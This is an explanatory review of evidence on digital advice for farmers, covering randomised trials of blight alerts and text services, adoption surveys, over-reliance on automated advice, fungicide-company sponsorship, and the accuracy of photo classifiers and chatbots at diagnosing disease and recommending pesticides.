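- in 180 villages, none of the farmers in the study would get alerts
- in 125 villages, all of them would
- in 110 villages, only some of them would, to show whether the information spread to their neighbours.

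With that sample, the trial could reliably detect a yield change of about 5%.

In *Agricultural Risk*, a summary of his research, Barnett-Howell reports that the alerts reduced farmers' crop losses to blight and raised their fertiliser spending, yields and expected profits. The Innovation Commission puts the increases at 8% for fertiliser and 7% for yields.

A simple calculation of spray costs and crop losses leaves out the benefit of the extra fertiliser. A farmer who expects blight may not want to spend much on the crop. If an alert makes a total loss less likely, spending more on fertiliser becomes more worthwhile, and the farmer can gain even in a year with little blight.

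Innovation Commission attributes the higher yields to the extra fertiliser. That can't be the whole explanation, because 8% more fertiliser would rarely produce 7% more potatoes. Some of the gain probably came from the reduction in blight. The trial can't separate the two effects, since it randomised the alerts and not the fertiliser.

The benefits also didn't reach every farmer. Barnett-Howell finds in *No Small Potatoes* that the alerts reduced losses and increased investment only among farmers who could verify that they were accurate. If half the farmers could do this, an average yield gain of 7% would mean a 14% gain for those farmers and none for the rest.

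Blight alerts are hard to check because a farmer who sprays after an alert and sees no blight can't tell whether the spray worked or the alert was a false alarm. Finding out takes a comparison, such as a neighbour's unsprayed field. The registered design randomised who received the alerts but not who could check them, so the farmers who could check may also have been more experienced or better connected. Still, the result suggests that an accurate warning isn't enough if farmers can't find out that it is accurate.

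Other sources claim bigger benefits for GEOPOTATO. A page from CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, cites an evaluation by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, which found that users had 15% higher yields in 2018–19 and were €200 better off than non-users. mPower, which runs the service, also claims 15% higher yields and 26% savings on expenses.

These yield gains are about twice the 7% found in the randomised trial. Weather could explain part of the gap, because the figures come from different seasons and alerts help more in a bad blight year. But the farmers who chose to use GEOPOTATO may well have had better yields to begin with. The system is also based on Wageningen's research, so Wageningen's evaluation wasn't fully independent. The trial's figure is the better estimate of the alerts' effect.

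### How these results compare with other trials

Cole and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, which pooled seven digital advice programmes in Asia and Africa and found an average yield gain of 4%. Yields rose by less than this in Odisha and by more in Bangladesh. This makes sense because Ama Krushi gave general advice on rice, while GEOPOTATO warned of a single disease that can destroy the crop. Because the services differ so much, their average gain is only a rough guide to what a new one will achieve.

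Trials of plain weather forecasts have also had mixed results. Innovation Commission lists four that estimated higher profits or lower costs, with gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. The $5 appears to be the uncertain average from Odisha. In Colombia, farmers who received forecasts and crop prices by text message spent about $103 less on labour, but this estimate is also imprecise. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a text service with forecasts and prices didn't change what farmers did. Farmers there received up to a hundred messages a month, so many of them may have overlooked the forecasts.

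### Do farmers end up spraying more or less?

The plot trials mostly started from a heavy spray programme, but many small farms spray little. A farmer who can't afford fungicide, or doesn't know when to use it, may need to spray more.

Good advice can lead one farmer to spray less and a neighbour to spray more. Suppose a crop needs four sprays this season, and without advice one farmer would have sprayed seven times and the other once. If both follow the advice and spray four times, the first saves three sprays, probably with little change in yield, while the second pays for three more and harvests a larger crop. Average pesticide use across the two farms stays the same, so a study that measured only the average would not detect either change.

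Farmers in the Odisha trial seem to have been doing too little to control pests and disease. In the first season, the share of farmers using pesticides rose by a few percentage points among those with the service. Severe losses to pests and disease were lower in the second season, although the trial can't show that the pesticides were the reason. This result doesn't support the hope that digital advice will reduce pesticide use, but the farmers were probably better off.

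Personalised advice had the opposite effect in Kenya. Farmers in the photo villages spent about 24% less on pesticides than those who got standard advice, with no clear change in yield. Pesticides here are mostly insecticides, because the survey counted fungicides and herbicides separately. Fungicide spending didn't change significantly in either country, nor did pesticide spending in India. Ceballos and colleagues compared dozens of outcomes, so a single significant fall in one country could easily be due to chance.

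It is harder to predict how the blight alerts in Bangladesh would affect fungicide use. Farmers there already spray a lot of fungicide, often harming their own health, yet blight still destroys much of the crop in bad years. This suggests that timing is a large part of the problem. Better-timed sprays could reduce blight without changing the total amount used. Fungicide spending was one of the trial's main outcomes, but Barnett-Howell's summary of the season gives no figure for it.

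According to the CGIAR page, GEOPOTATO greatly reduces how often farmers spray because it recommends spraying only when necessary. The reduction depends on farmers not spraying when they receive no alert. The service alerts them when to spray but doesn't tell them when spraying is unnecessary, so a cautious farmer could keep to the usual routine and add a spray after every alert.

Weather forecasts can also prevent wasted sprays. In the Pakistani trial, farmers who received forecasts were less likely to apply pesticides ahead of heavy rain that would have washed some of the product into the soil and streams. Farmers who postpone spraying until a dry day still spray the same number of times, but each spray works better.

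### What about chatbots?

No randomised trial has yet reported whether farmers with a chatbot grow more or earn more than farmers without one. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes a small but encouraging test in the United States, where ChatGPT-4o made the decisions for one plot in a farm management contest, using data on the soil, the weather and past performance. The plot had an above-average yield and finished in the top third. This shows that a chatbot can manage a crop competently, but an average contestant with a single plot also has a fair chance of finishing in the top third. The researchers also supplied the data and carried out the decisions, and a small farm may not be able to do either.

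Two large trials of Digital Green's FarmerChat are under way, and neither has posted results in the trial registry. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) covers about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. In half the villages, the research team installs the app on farmers' phones and advises them on how to ask it questions. In half of each group, farmers also watch a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions. The trial runs until March 2027. Its primary outcomes are knowledge and farming practices, and its secondary outcomes are productivity and income. Because farmers get help setting up the app, the results may be better than those for people who download it on their own.

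The other trial, in Ethiopia, runs until January 2028. Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, plan to include 317 villages and about 2,600 farmers. In a third of the villages, government extension agents learn to use FarmerChat. In another third, the agents also encourage farmers to use it themselves. The remaining villages get neither. The trial should show whether a chatbot helps more when agents use it or when farmers do.

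A third trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, began in June 2026 in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. Its outcomes include yields and gross margins. Because all the farmers can use the AI tool, the trial will be more useful for comparing ways of giving the advice than for finding out whether having the tool helps.

The Ethiopian results, when they arrive, may not settle whether FarmerChat raises incomes. The researchers calculate that their trial can reliably detect a rise in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more. If FarmerChat raised revenue by 4%, in line with the average yield gain from older digital services, the trial would probably not detect it. It could detect much smaller changes in what farmers do, such as an increase of 3.5 percentage points in the share using chemical fertiliser.

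## How do farmers respond to automated advice?

Many farmers never use an automated system, and those who use one often spray earlier than it advises or add sprays of their own. Some probably follow bad advice without checking it, though no experiment seems to have tested this with farmers. Advice can also change which product farmers choose. When blight alerts in Bangladesh named one company's fungicides, more farmers reported using that company's products.

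### Why many farmers never start

Most of the evidence on non-use comes from European surveys. At workshops in the winter of 2019–20, the IPM Decisions project surveyed 149 farmers in 11 countries. Akaka, García-Gallego and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Support Systems adoption in pesticide management*, counted 78% of them as users of a decision-support system. The share among all European farmers is probably much lower, because farmers with no interest in these systems had little reason to attend. Akaka and colleagues also describe uptake as low.

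Farmers with more land were more likely to use a DSS and more willing to pay for one. This may be largely because they can spread the fixed costs over more hectares. The invented system in the section on reliability saved €16.80 per hectare compared with always spraying. If the subscription and the time to use it cost €300 a year, a farmer would need at least 18 hectares to recover that cost. A farmer with five hectares would lose over €200 a year.

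On average, these farmers rated the importance of ease of use at 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for a low price. Farmers who occasionally went to demonstrations were more likely to use a decision-support system, but that doesn't prove that demonstrations persuade anyone, because farmers who already use a system may be keener to attend.

Half the farmers were willing to pay for a decision-support system. Those who had used one before were more willing, but trust made surprisingly little difference. Average trust in these systems was only 2.8 out of 5, but the farmers trusted advice from colleagues and friends about as little (2.7 each), so they seem to have been wary of advice in general.

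Akaka and colleagues also suggest that farmers may take a low price as a sign of an unreliable system. I doubt their data support this. The survey measured how much farmers cared about a low price, and those who cared more were, unsurprisingly, less willing to pay.

Farmers and their advisers give different reasons for being reluctant to use decision-support systems. According to Ramsden and colleagues, reluctant farmers distrusted the systems and thought they lacked the computer skills to use them. Advisers more often had trouble finding reliable, independent information about the systems. Most advisers saw the systems as an addition to their work, not a replacement for it. UVM's *Farm advisors trust their gut over algorithms* describes a choice experiment in which American crop advisers had a similar preference.

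A more recent survey by Furiosi, Marinko and colleagues (2026), *Drivers and barriers to DSS adoption in European crop protection*, covered 107 people in 20 countries, though only 25 of them were farmers. They sorted the 78 users and 29 non-users into groups with similar answers. Users differed mainly in whether they found the advice reliable and useful, and non-users in whether they thought a system existed for their type of farming. Some non-users had never heard of these tools, and others thought small farms couldn't afford them.

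Familiarity with automated advice does not necessarily build trust in it. In one group of about ten users, nearly all belonged to IPMWORKS, the network of demonstration farms, and more than 80% had used the IPM Decisions platform. Their trust in the advice was still moderate or low.

*Overcoming Barriers to the Adoption of Decision Support Systems* (2025) recommends free trials, practical workshops, clear instructions and involving farmers in development. It draws on answers from 31 farmers and 94 advisers, researchers and developers. But 39% of the farmers had a master's degree or a doctorate, so their answers may not be a good guide to what would help someone who struggles with software.

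Some farmers have good reasons not to use decision-support systems. Ramsden and colleagues list two: many systems cover a single disease when the farmer has several to control, and some allow a higher risk of a severe epidemic than a farmer can accept. Insurance might persuade a very risk-averse farmer to use a system, but better instructions wouldn't.

### Would farmers rather hear it from a person?

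In *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 250 German farmers about advice on spraying wheat with fungicide. Most preferred a human adviser to an AI tool that performed equally well at the same price. To make up for this, the AI tool would have to outperform the adviser by 11–30% or, if it performed only as well, be 21–56% cheaper.

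An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (2025), describes the experiment. Each farmer made three choices between an adviser and an AI tool, with past success rates of 85%, 90% or 95%. Advice counted as successful if following it had left a farmer better off than their usual practice would have. The farmers then used a slider to show how much extra they would pay for their preferred option.

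With those success rates, the AI tool was never more than ten percentage points ahead. The upper part of the 11–30% range is therefore an extrapolation, and no tool could reach it against a good adviser, because being 30% better than someone who is right 85% of the time would mean being right more than 100% of the time. A developer could persuade the most reluctant farmers only with a lower price or some advantage other than accuracy.

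Massfeller and colleagues treat this reluctance as a cognitive bias, which may be too harsh. Most of the farmers had rather bad experiences with older decision-support tools and good to excellent ones with their advisers. Someone with that history could reasonably doubt that a new tool has a 95% success rate. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for the advice or risk a crop on it.

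### Messages that change little

Reaching farmers by text message avoids the problem of getting them to open an app, but it doesn't guarantee a response. The Pest Risk Information Service (PRISE) predicts the best time to apply pesticide against particular insects. In late 2020, Precision Development (PxD), the nonprofit behind Ama Krushi, tested its messages on 49,498 Kenyan farmers who grew maize, beans or tomatoes and had planted late. (That is the stated total, but the two groups add up to 49,426.)

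All the farmers were already getting general crop advice by text. A randomly chosen group also received PRISE advice every two weeks, with encouragement to text a keyword for more information. PxD's *PRISE* gives these differences between the groups:

| | Maize | Beans | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who opened the crop's information menu at least once | +1.2 points | +2.9 points | +3.6 points |
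| Number of times farmers opened it | +7.1% | +20.5% | +14.8% |
| Farmers who opted out of the crop messages | +2.0 points | +1.2 points | +0.8 points |

Among the 18,431 maize farmers who received the messages, about 370 more opted out than would have without them, while only about 220 more used the menu. PxD thinks the farmers may have been tired of getting so many texts.

More than 85% of farmers said the predictions were accurate, so distrust doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In a follow-up survey, farmers' main reason for not applying the recommended pesticide was its cost, which more messages can't solve. The trial measured farmers' phone use much better than their work in the field, so it can't show how many extra farmers treated their crop.

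The way a system presents its advice may also affect whether farmers use it. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a test of soil and irrigation advice at two sites. Farmers had a dashboard for 15 days and had largely stopped using it by the second week. They then had a WhatsApp chatbot for 15 days and used it nearly every day. This is encouraging for chatbots, but the chatbot always came second, and the test was too short to show whether farmers would lose interest by the second month.

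### Spraying earlier or more often than advised

Swiss potato growers often spray against late blight before they need to, at least according to the official advice. Möhring, Wuepper and colleagues (2020), in *Why farmers deviate from recommended pesticide timing*, compared daily spray records with regional recommendations. They found that 36% of applications came earlier than recommended. (The other 64% weren't necessarily on time, because some may have been late.)

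The main factors were how much money a grower stood to lose from infection, how susceptible the variety was, and how much disease there was that year. Each can be a good reason to spray early. A regional recommendation can't account for every grower's potential losses, and the earlier calculations show how much those losses matter.

In the invented example, the chance of an epidemic without a warning was about 3.4%, well below the 12.5% at which a €40 spray pays for itself. That threshold is based on a loss of €400 per hectare. For a grower with a more valuable crop who stands to lose €1,600 per hectare, the threshold falls to about 3.1%, so that grower should spray even without a warning.

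An extra or early spray can also make sense when the farmer has information that the system lacks. For example, there may be blight in the next field, heavy rain may have washed off the last spray, or the ground may soon be too wet for a tractor. A bad epidemic last year is a weaker reason, unless it left infected tubers nearby.

Spraying early has a drawback even when the grower would have had to spray anyway. If a spray protects the crop for eight days, applying it three days early also ends the protection three days early, so the grower has to spray again sooner or leave the crop exposed. Over an 80-day season, spraying every eight days instead of every ten raises the number of sprays from eight to ten.

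*GeoPotato (Bangladesh)* (2018), a set of preliminary results from Precision Agriculture for Development (now PxD), reports that most farmers followed GEOPOTATO's spray alerts but also sprayed at other times. It doesn't give the number of extra sprays. Some were probably reasonable, but this pattern makes it harder to believe the promoters' claim that the service greatly reduced spraying.

Warnings may also prompt farmers to act sooner. In Ethiopia, farmers with more exposure to information about wheat rust applied fungicide earlier, according to *Early warning and advisory*. Farmers also sprayed earlier where a model predicted more yellow rust spores, though there was no such pattern for stem rust. These associations don't come from a trial, so farmers may have been responding to rust they could see, and better-informed farmers may have been quicker to spray anyway.

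### Learning the rule and leaving the system

A farmer who stops using a system hasn't necessarily rejected it. Few growers consult disease models regularly for years. Many of the benefits come indirectly, through better recommendations from advisers and a better understanding of the disease. For example, a potato grower who has followed blight warnings for a few seasons may learn that two mild, humid days in a row are dangerous, and no longer need the email warnings.

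Denmark's Crop Protection Online seems to reach farmers partly through advisers. Jørgensen, Noe and colleagues describe it in *Decision support systems* as widely used by advisers and as a learning tool for students. A farmer can benefit from it without logging in. Furiosi and colleagues note that surveys may underestimate farmers' use of these systems because they miss use by advisers.

A remembered rule can go out of date. In Britain, the Hutton Criteria replaced the Smith Period as the weather rule for predicting potato blight risk in 2017. A grower who learned the old rule and stopped checking before then could now react several days late.

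It is less clear whether long use makes farmers better or worse at scouting, which means walking through a crop to look for disease. No studies seem to have followed farmers for several years and then tested them without the tool. The effect probably depends on what the tool requires them to do. Crop Protection Online's simplified wheat tools require users to count infected plants, which gives them regular practice. A weather model that needs no field observations doesn't provide that practice, and a farmer who trusts it completely may stop scouting.

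How much farmers learn from photo apps may depend on how they use them. A farmer who guesses the disease before checking the app learns something each time the app is right, but one who photographs every spot without thinking may learn very little. Researchers could test this by giving the app to a random half of a group of farmers, taking it away after two or three seasons, and then asking everyone in the group to identify diseases and estimate their incidence in real fields.

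### Following advice without enough checking

Over-reliance means following a recommendation without the checks that the system's actual error rate justifies. Following a good system closely can be sensible and isn't over-reliance in itself. In the invented example, skipping a spray when there was no warning led to a missed epidemic about 3.4% of the time, and each missed epidemic cost an extra €280 per hectare. If walking the field would catch half of these epidemics early enough to spray, the inspection would be worth about €5 per hectare. If the system missed three times as many epidemics, the inspection would be worth about €14 per hectare.

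To make this judgement, a farmer needs to know roughly how often the system is wrong, which is hard to judge from experience. The table shows what a farmer who follows the advice would see, assuming the spray works.

| Advice | Would disease have come without a spray? | What the farmer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Spray | Yes | A healthy crop |
| Spray | No | A healthy crop |
| Don't spray | Yes | A diseased crop |
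| Don't spray | No | A healthy crop |

Farmers notice when a system misses an epidemic, but once they have sprayed, they can't tell a false alarm from a correct warning. A system that recommends far too many sprays could therefore keep a farmer's trust for years, while a better one could lose it after one bad season. Leaving a small strip unsprayed would let the farmer check, although this is risky with a disease that spreads as fast as late blight. In Barnett-Howell's 2019–20 trial of the GEOPOTATO service, described in the previous section, the alerts reduced losses only among farmers who could verify the alerts' accuracy.

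I found no experiment that gave farmers or agronomists wrong automated advice to see whether they would notice. The closest evidence comes from other fields and is only an analogy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues asked people questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

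In one study, when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no real difference between the two. Participants tended to trust the chatbot at first and became more sceptical only when they saw it make mistakes. If farmers behave similarly, they may keep following advice to spray when they don't need to, because they rarely find out that the advice was wrong.

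In one of the experiments, participants followed advice from chatbots 83% of the time and advice from humans 65% of the time, even though the German farmers said they would prefer human advice. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the comparison only loosely resembles one between an agronomist and an app. Still, a farmer who says in a survey that AI advice is worth less might find it quite persuasive in conversation.

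Medical researchers call relying too much on automated recommendations "automation bias." *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, cites earlier work in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect advice. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that doctors who weren't radiologists depended more on the AI and were more vulnerable to its errors. But doctors did badly on the same cases without AI, so some may just have been hard.

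Farmers who have no agronomist to ask have the most to gain from a chatbot, but may be least able to spot its mistakes. A general warning may not help much. The AI app blamed for a Chinese farmer's loss of 25 acres of sesame carried a notice asking users to verify its answers, according to Strip-Till Farmer's *AI advice kills 25 acres of farmer's crop*.

*Pezego-HITL* (2026) reports a survey of 36 Ghanaian farmers, in which respondents strongly agreed that they trusted an AI-written recommendation more when they knew an extension officer had verified it. The survey recorded only their opinions and didn't test whether they could tell good advice from bad. If a busy officer approved drafts without reading them properly, farmers would trust the advice more even though it was no better.

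### When a fungicide seller is behind the advice

Pesticide companies are obvious candidates to fund free advice for farmers. PxD and mPower tested one such arrangement with Bayer by randomly assigning potato farmers to one of two versions of the GEOPOTATO alerts. According to PxD's registry entry for the experiment, *The Influence of Bayer-branded GeoPotato Alerts on Farmers' Behavior and Perceptions*, 839 farmers received ordinary alerts that named only the chemicals to use, and 708 received alerts that recommended Bayer's fungicides by name.

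PxD reports that the branded alerts increased the use of Bayer products by 18% in relative terms, from 54.5% of farmers to 64.1%, so about one farmer in ten changed what they used. The entry gives no margin of error. If PxD randomised farmers individually and all of them answered the survey, a simple calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 percentage points, or a relative increase of roughly 8% to 28%.

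The experiment measured what farmers said they used, not what they bought, so farmers who had just received several messages about Bayer might have been more likely to mention its products. But the branded alerts had no significant effect on whether farmers could recall the brand or recognise its products, which makes this explanation less likely. Another possible explanation is that some farmers showed the message to a shopkeeper.

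The branded alerts also had no large effect on farmers' trust in the service or their willingness to follow it. PxD takes this as support for funding advice through sponsorship. It could equally be a reason for concern, because it suggests farmers didn't become more sceptical when a seller's name appeared in the advice.

PxD's entry doesn't report how Bayer's fungicides compared with the alternatives in effectiveness or price, or the total number of sprays, so it's unclear whether the farmers lost anything. If Bayer's fungicides worked better or cost the same, naming them may have done no harm. If they were equally effective but cost €5 more per hectare for each spray, a farmer who switched to them for ten sprays would lose €50 per hectare.

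A fungicide company's influence over when farmers spray could be a bigger problem than its influence over which brand they use. In the invented drier region, the original system recommended 42 sprays in 100 seasons. Lowering its warning threshold, as in the earlier example, would raise that to about 59. The company would sell 41% more fungicide, while the farmer's average cost would rise by only €2.48 per hectare per season. Hardly any farmer would notice, especially as the sprays prompted by the extra false alarms would seem to have worked.

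A company that controls both the product and the threshold for warnings would have a reason to issue too many warnings, and farmers would have little chance of finding out. There is no evidence that Bayer did anything like this. In the experiment, both groups received the same core service, and only the product recommendation differed.

Pesticide sellers already influence spraying in person. *What Socio-Economic and Political Factors Lead to Global Pesticide Dependence?* reports that suppliers are often the main source of information for farmers in developing countries, and cites a study in which Chinese cotton farmers who relied on suppliers tended to use too much pesticide. Farmers with worse pest problems may also visit suppliers more often, so the advice may not explain all of the difference.

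A sponsored alert based on an independent disease model could still be an improvement for a farmer whose only other adviser is the local dealer. Rules that separate advice from sales would remove the conflict of interest, but someone else would have to pay for the alerts.

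## How accurate are photo diagnosis and chatbots when the question is what to spray?

Photo apps and chatbots can help a farmer narrow down a problem, but they aren't accurate enough to be the only basis for choosing a pesticide. In tests published in 2026, general-purpose AI models often named the wrong disease from a photo. Chatbots do much better on textbook questions about farming, but they do badly on the details of pesticide labels, which farmers need most when they are about to spray. Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, so the best current tools are probably more accurate.

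### Four steps that can each go wrong

To advise on what to spray, a tool has to identify the problem, judge whether treatment is worthwhile, choose an effective product registered for that crop in that country, and give the right dose, timing and safety interval (the days to wait between the last spray and harvest).

In an invented example, a tool gets the first step right 80% of the time, the second 85%, the third 80% and the fourth 85%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps were right. The chance of fully correct advice is then:

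*0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.46*

None of the four figures looks alarming, yet the farmer gets fully correct advice less than half the time. Even a perfect diagnosis would raise the total only to 58%. If all four steps were equally accurate, the results would be:

| Accuracy of each step | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

Some misdiagnoses do no harm. The fungicide mancozeb protects potatoes against both early and late blight, so a farmer who confuses the two may still buy a useful product. Other misdiagnoses are much more harmful. A fungicide does nothing against a virus, and a farmer whose app calls a leaf with late blight healthy could lose the crop.

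A photo helps least with deciding whether to spray. A picture of one leaf doesn't show how many other plants are infected or whether next week will be wet, and both affect whether a spray will pay for itself.

### How an image classifier names a disease

The image-recognition model in a photo app is usually a classifier. Developers give it thousands of photos that experts have labelled, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It then scores each disease on its list for a new photo, and the app shows the one with the highest score. Many classifiers scale the scores to add up to 100%.

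A photo classifier can mislead a farmer when the real problem isn't on its list of diagnoses. Suppose a potato classifier has three options (early blight, late blight and healthy), and a farmer photographs a leaf yellowed by a lack of magnesium. The scores for the three options still have to add up to 100%, so the app might report early blight at 70%. The farmer then buys a fungicide for a plant that needs fertiliser. A disease new to the region causes the same problem. Developers can add a "none of these" option or have the app give no answer when every score is low, but an unfamiliar leaf can still get a high score.

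Adding every possible cause to the list would take a lot of work. Rai, Boyd and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Site-Specific Disease and Pest Management in Precision Agriculture* that labelled photos are slow and expensive to collect, and that classifiers often need more training for a new crop, disease or setting. They add that identifying a disease often takes a plant pathologist and sometimes a laboratory test. In those cases, a better classifier might not help, because the photo may not contain the information needed to identify the disease.

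### From laboratory photos to the field

Early classifiers looked far more accurate than they were. Many were trained on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 photos covering 14 crops and 26 diseases. The photos were easy to classify because they were taken under controlled conditions. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016), Mohanty and colleagues reported that their classifier correctly identified over 99% of PlantVillage photos not used in training, but its accuracy fell to about 31% on photos from other sources.

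One likely reason is that a classifier can learn from anything correlated with a label, including the lighting and the background. If most of the late blight photos were taken in one session on a grey table, the classifier can use the table to identify the disease. A later collection, PlantDoc, added photos from real fields, but only 2,598 of them.

A tool can be wrong quite often and still be better than the advice a farmer would otherwise get. Mrisho and colleagues (2020) tested Nuru, a PlantVillage phone app that works offline, on cassava in East Africa. Nuru identified symptoms correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40–58% for extension workers and 18–31% for farmers. When the app checked six leaves per plant, its accuracy rose to 74–88%.

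This is encouraging, but cassava was a fairly easy case, with two virus diseases and one mite to tell apart. The test also covered only the first of the four steps. An extension worker who is worse at identifying a disease may still know which products the local shop sells and whether the farmer can afford them.

### General-purpose models and crop photos

Farmers can now also send a photo to a general-purpose AI model, which can discuss almost any crop without special training. *SAGE* (2026), a study from Iowa State University and New York University, tested one such model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, by giving it a photo and a list of possible diseases. In the version of the test with the most help, the model could also read symptom descriptions and look at up to eight labelled photos for comparison.

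| Crop | Possible diseases | Test photos | Correct from the photo alone | Correct with descriptions and comparison photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean | 25 | 74 | 31% | 49% |
| Maize | 30 | 88 | 42% | 60% |
| Tomato | 20 | 88 | 52% | 76% |
| Mango | 4 | 40 | 93% | 98% |

The mango scores are high partly because there were only four options, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. An app that advertises 95% accuracy may also score that high because it has only a few options to choose from.

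These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 49% for soybean runs from about 38% to 60%. The test was also easier than diagnosis in a real field, because a farmer wouldn't normally supply a list of possible diseases, and the researchers had used an AI model to remove photos that didn't match the written symptoms. That removed wrongly labelled photos, but probably also unusual cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

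Cost is another obstacle. A diagnosis using eight comparison photos cost $0.21 on average. FarmerChat's yearly budget of 33 rupees per farmer, about $0.40, wouldn't cover two diagnoses. Claude Opus, a larger model, was more accurate but cost roughly twice as much.

A larger test gave worse results. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Botanist*, asked 18 models a series of questions about plant photos. Google's Gemini-3-Flash was the best at naming the disease and scored 0.444 out of 1, but it received the correct answers to earlier questions about the same photo. When it had to rely on its own earlier answers, as it would with a farmer, it scored 0.347.

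The models were better at describing symptoms than at identifying the disease that caused them. Grok-4.1-Fast mentioned about half the symptoms on the reference list but scored only 0.224 for naming the disease. A detailed description of the symptoms might therefore well convince a farmer even when the diagnosis is wrong.

When Gemini-3-Flash was wrong, it named a disease more common than the real one 70% of the time. Guessing the more common disease is reasonable when two diseases look the same, but it fails farmers whose crops have a rare or newly arrived disease, who probably need the most help. The models also sometimes called diseased plants healthy, which Sakib and colleagues consider the most serious mistake.

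Two of the weaker models made better diagnoses when they first received a list of specific questions, such as whether the edges of the spots looked water-soaked. A farmer could try this by asking the chatbot what else could cause the symptoms and how to tell the causes apart.

### How a chatbot comes up with a dose

UC Weed Science's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions* explains that a language model has learned patterns and relationships between words from a vast amount of text. The model builds an answer by repeatedly calculating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next and adding it. It doesn't look up a dose unless its developers have connected it to something it can search.

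Suppose a Kenyan tomato grower asks a chatbot how much of a fungicide to mix into each litre of water. The chatbot's training text may include labels and leaflets from many countries, for products of different strengths. It might give "2 grams" a probability of 40%, "2.5 grams" 35% and "3 grams" 25%. All three answers read fluently, but only one may match the packet in the grower's hand. If the chatbot picks according to these probabilities, three neighbours could ask the same question and get three different doses.

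Chatbots have the same problem with safety intervals. In an old test by WSU Small Grains, a Washington State University website, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were asked how long to wait after using the herbicide Zidua before planting grass for seed. ChatGPT said four months, which was wrong, and Gemini said at least 30 days.

Pesticide registration is even harder for a model to get right because it depends on the country, the crop and the date. A model trained mostly on American text may recommend a product that Kenya has never approved, or one that a government withdrew after the training data ended. The farmer could not tell from the wording, because the same advice would have been correct in another place or year.

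### What retrieval and fine-tuning change

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents to work from, such as a current label. This makes a made-up dose less likely and lets the farmer check the source. But Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, warn that it is "not a full safety mechanism". The search may find the wrong passage, or the model may add something that isn't in the documents.

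Their report covers five farm chatbots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, several of which answer spoken questions. For those questions, one program turns the farmer's speech into text and another translates it into English before the search starts. In one case, the software misheard the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" and searched for mosquitoes. Each extra program can also fail, so the multiplication from the invented example applies here too.

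The type of search also matters. *Pezego-HITL*, a study of a Ghanaian advice system, measured how often an answer followed every pesticide rule in the test. The researchers used 1,240 simulated farm cases and compared several versions of the system with two language models.

| Version | With gpt-5.4-nano | With a smaller open model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% | 44% |
| With a search of text documents | 71% | 53% |
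| With a search of a pesticide database | 83% | 68% |
| With the database and an automatic check of each draft | 89% | 79% |
| Full system, which also reuses approved answers | 94% | 86% |

Text search helped less than the database because it finds passages that resemble the question. A page about using a fungicide on potatoes looks a lot like a question about using it on beans, even if the product isn't registered for beans. A database can check the crop, the product and the growth stage separately.

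Ghanaian extension officers also reviewed 135 of the system's draft reports and made substantial changes to 19, 16 of which involved the product or the dose. Not all of these changes corrected errors, since some only added a local brand name or an exact dilution.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Digital Green, which runs FarmerChat, tried this with farmers' questions from Bihar and answers that experts had checked. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, split the checked answers into single facts, such as how much fertiliser to apply and when, and compared them with the facts in the model's answers.

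For GPT-4o mini, fine-tuning raised the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the answer from 26% to 50%. But the share of the model's own facts that matched the experts' fell from 64% to 53%. (A fact that isn't on the experts' list may still be true, so this doesn't mean that 47% of the advice was wrong.)

Singh and colleagues think this trade-off is acceptable because leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. This is doubtful for doses, because a farmer who gets no dose can read the label, but one who gets a wrong dose may not think to check it. The trade-off may also be avoidable, since a version trained on far more data, much of it AI-generated, included 44% of the experts' facts, and 66% of its own facts matched theirs.

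On 200 pesticide questions, the fine-tuned system contradicted the experts in 1.4% of answers, down from 3.2%. That is about three answers instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance.

Fine-tuned models are also harder to keep current with product registrations. When a government withdraws a product, someone can update a database the same day, but a fine-tuned model may keep recommending the product until its developers retrain it.

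### How chatbots did on farming questions

In *Nature Food* in 2023, Tzachor and colleagues published one of the first tests of ChatGPT as a farm adviser. Accounts of the results differ. Koo, who took part in the test, writes in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* that the advice on weeds in Nigerian cassava was "not technically inaccurate", but was too generic or recommended things farmers might not be able to afford. The farm publication Ambrook quotes a harsher assessment that the chatbot gave inaccurate information on planting time, seed rate and fertiliser. Either way, the results are weak evidence of how current models perform.

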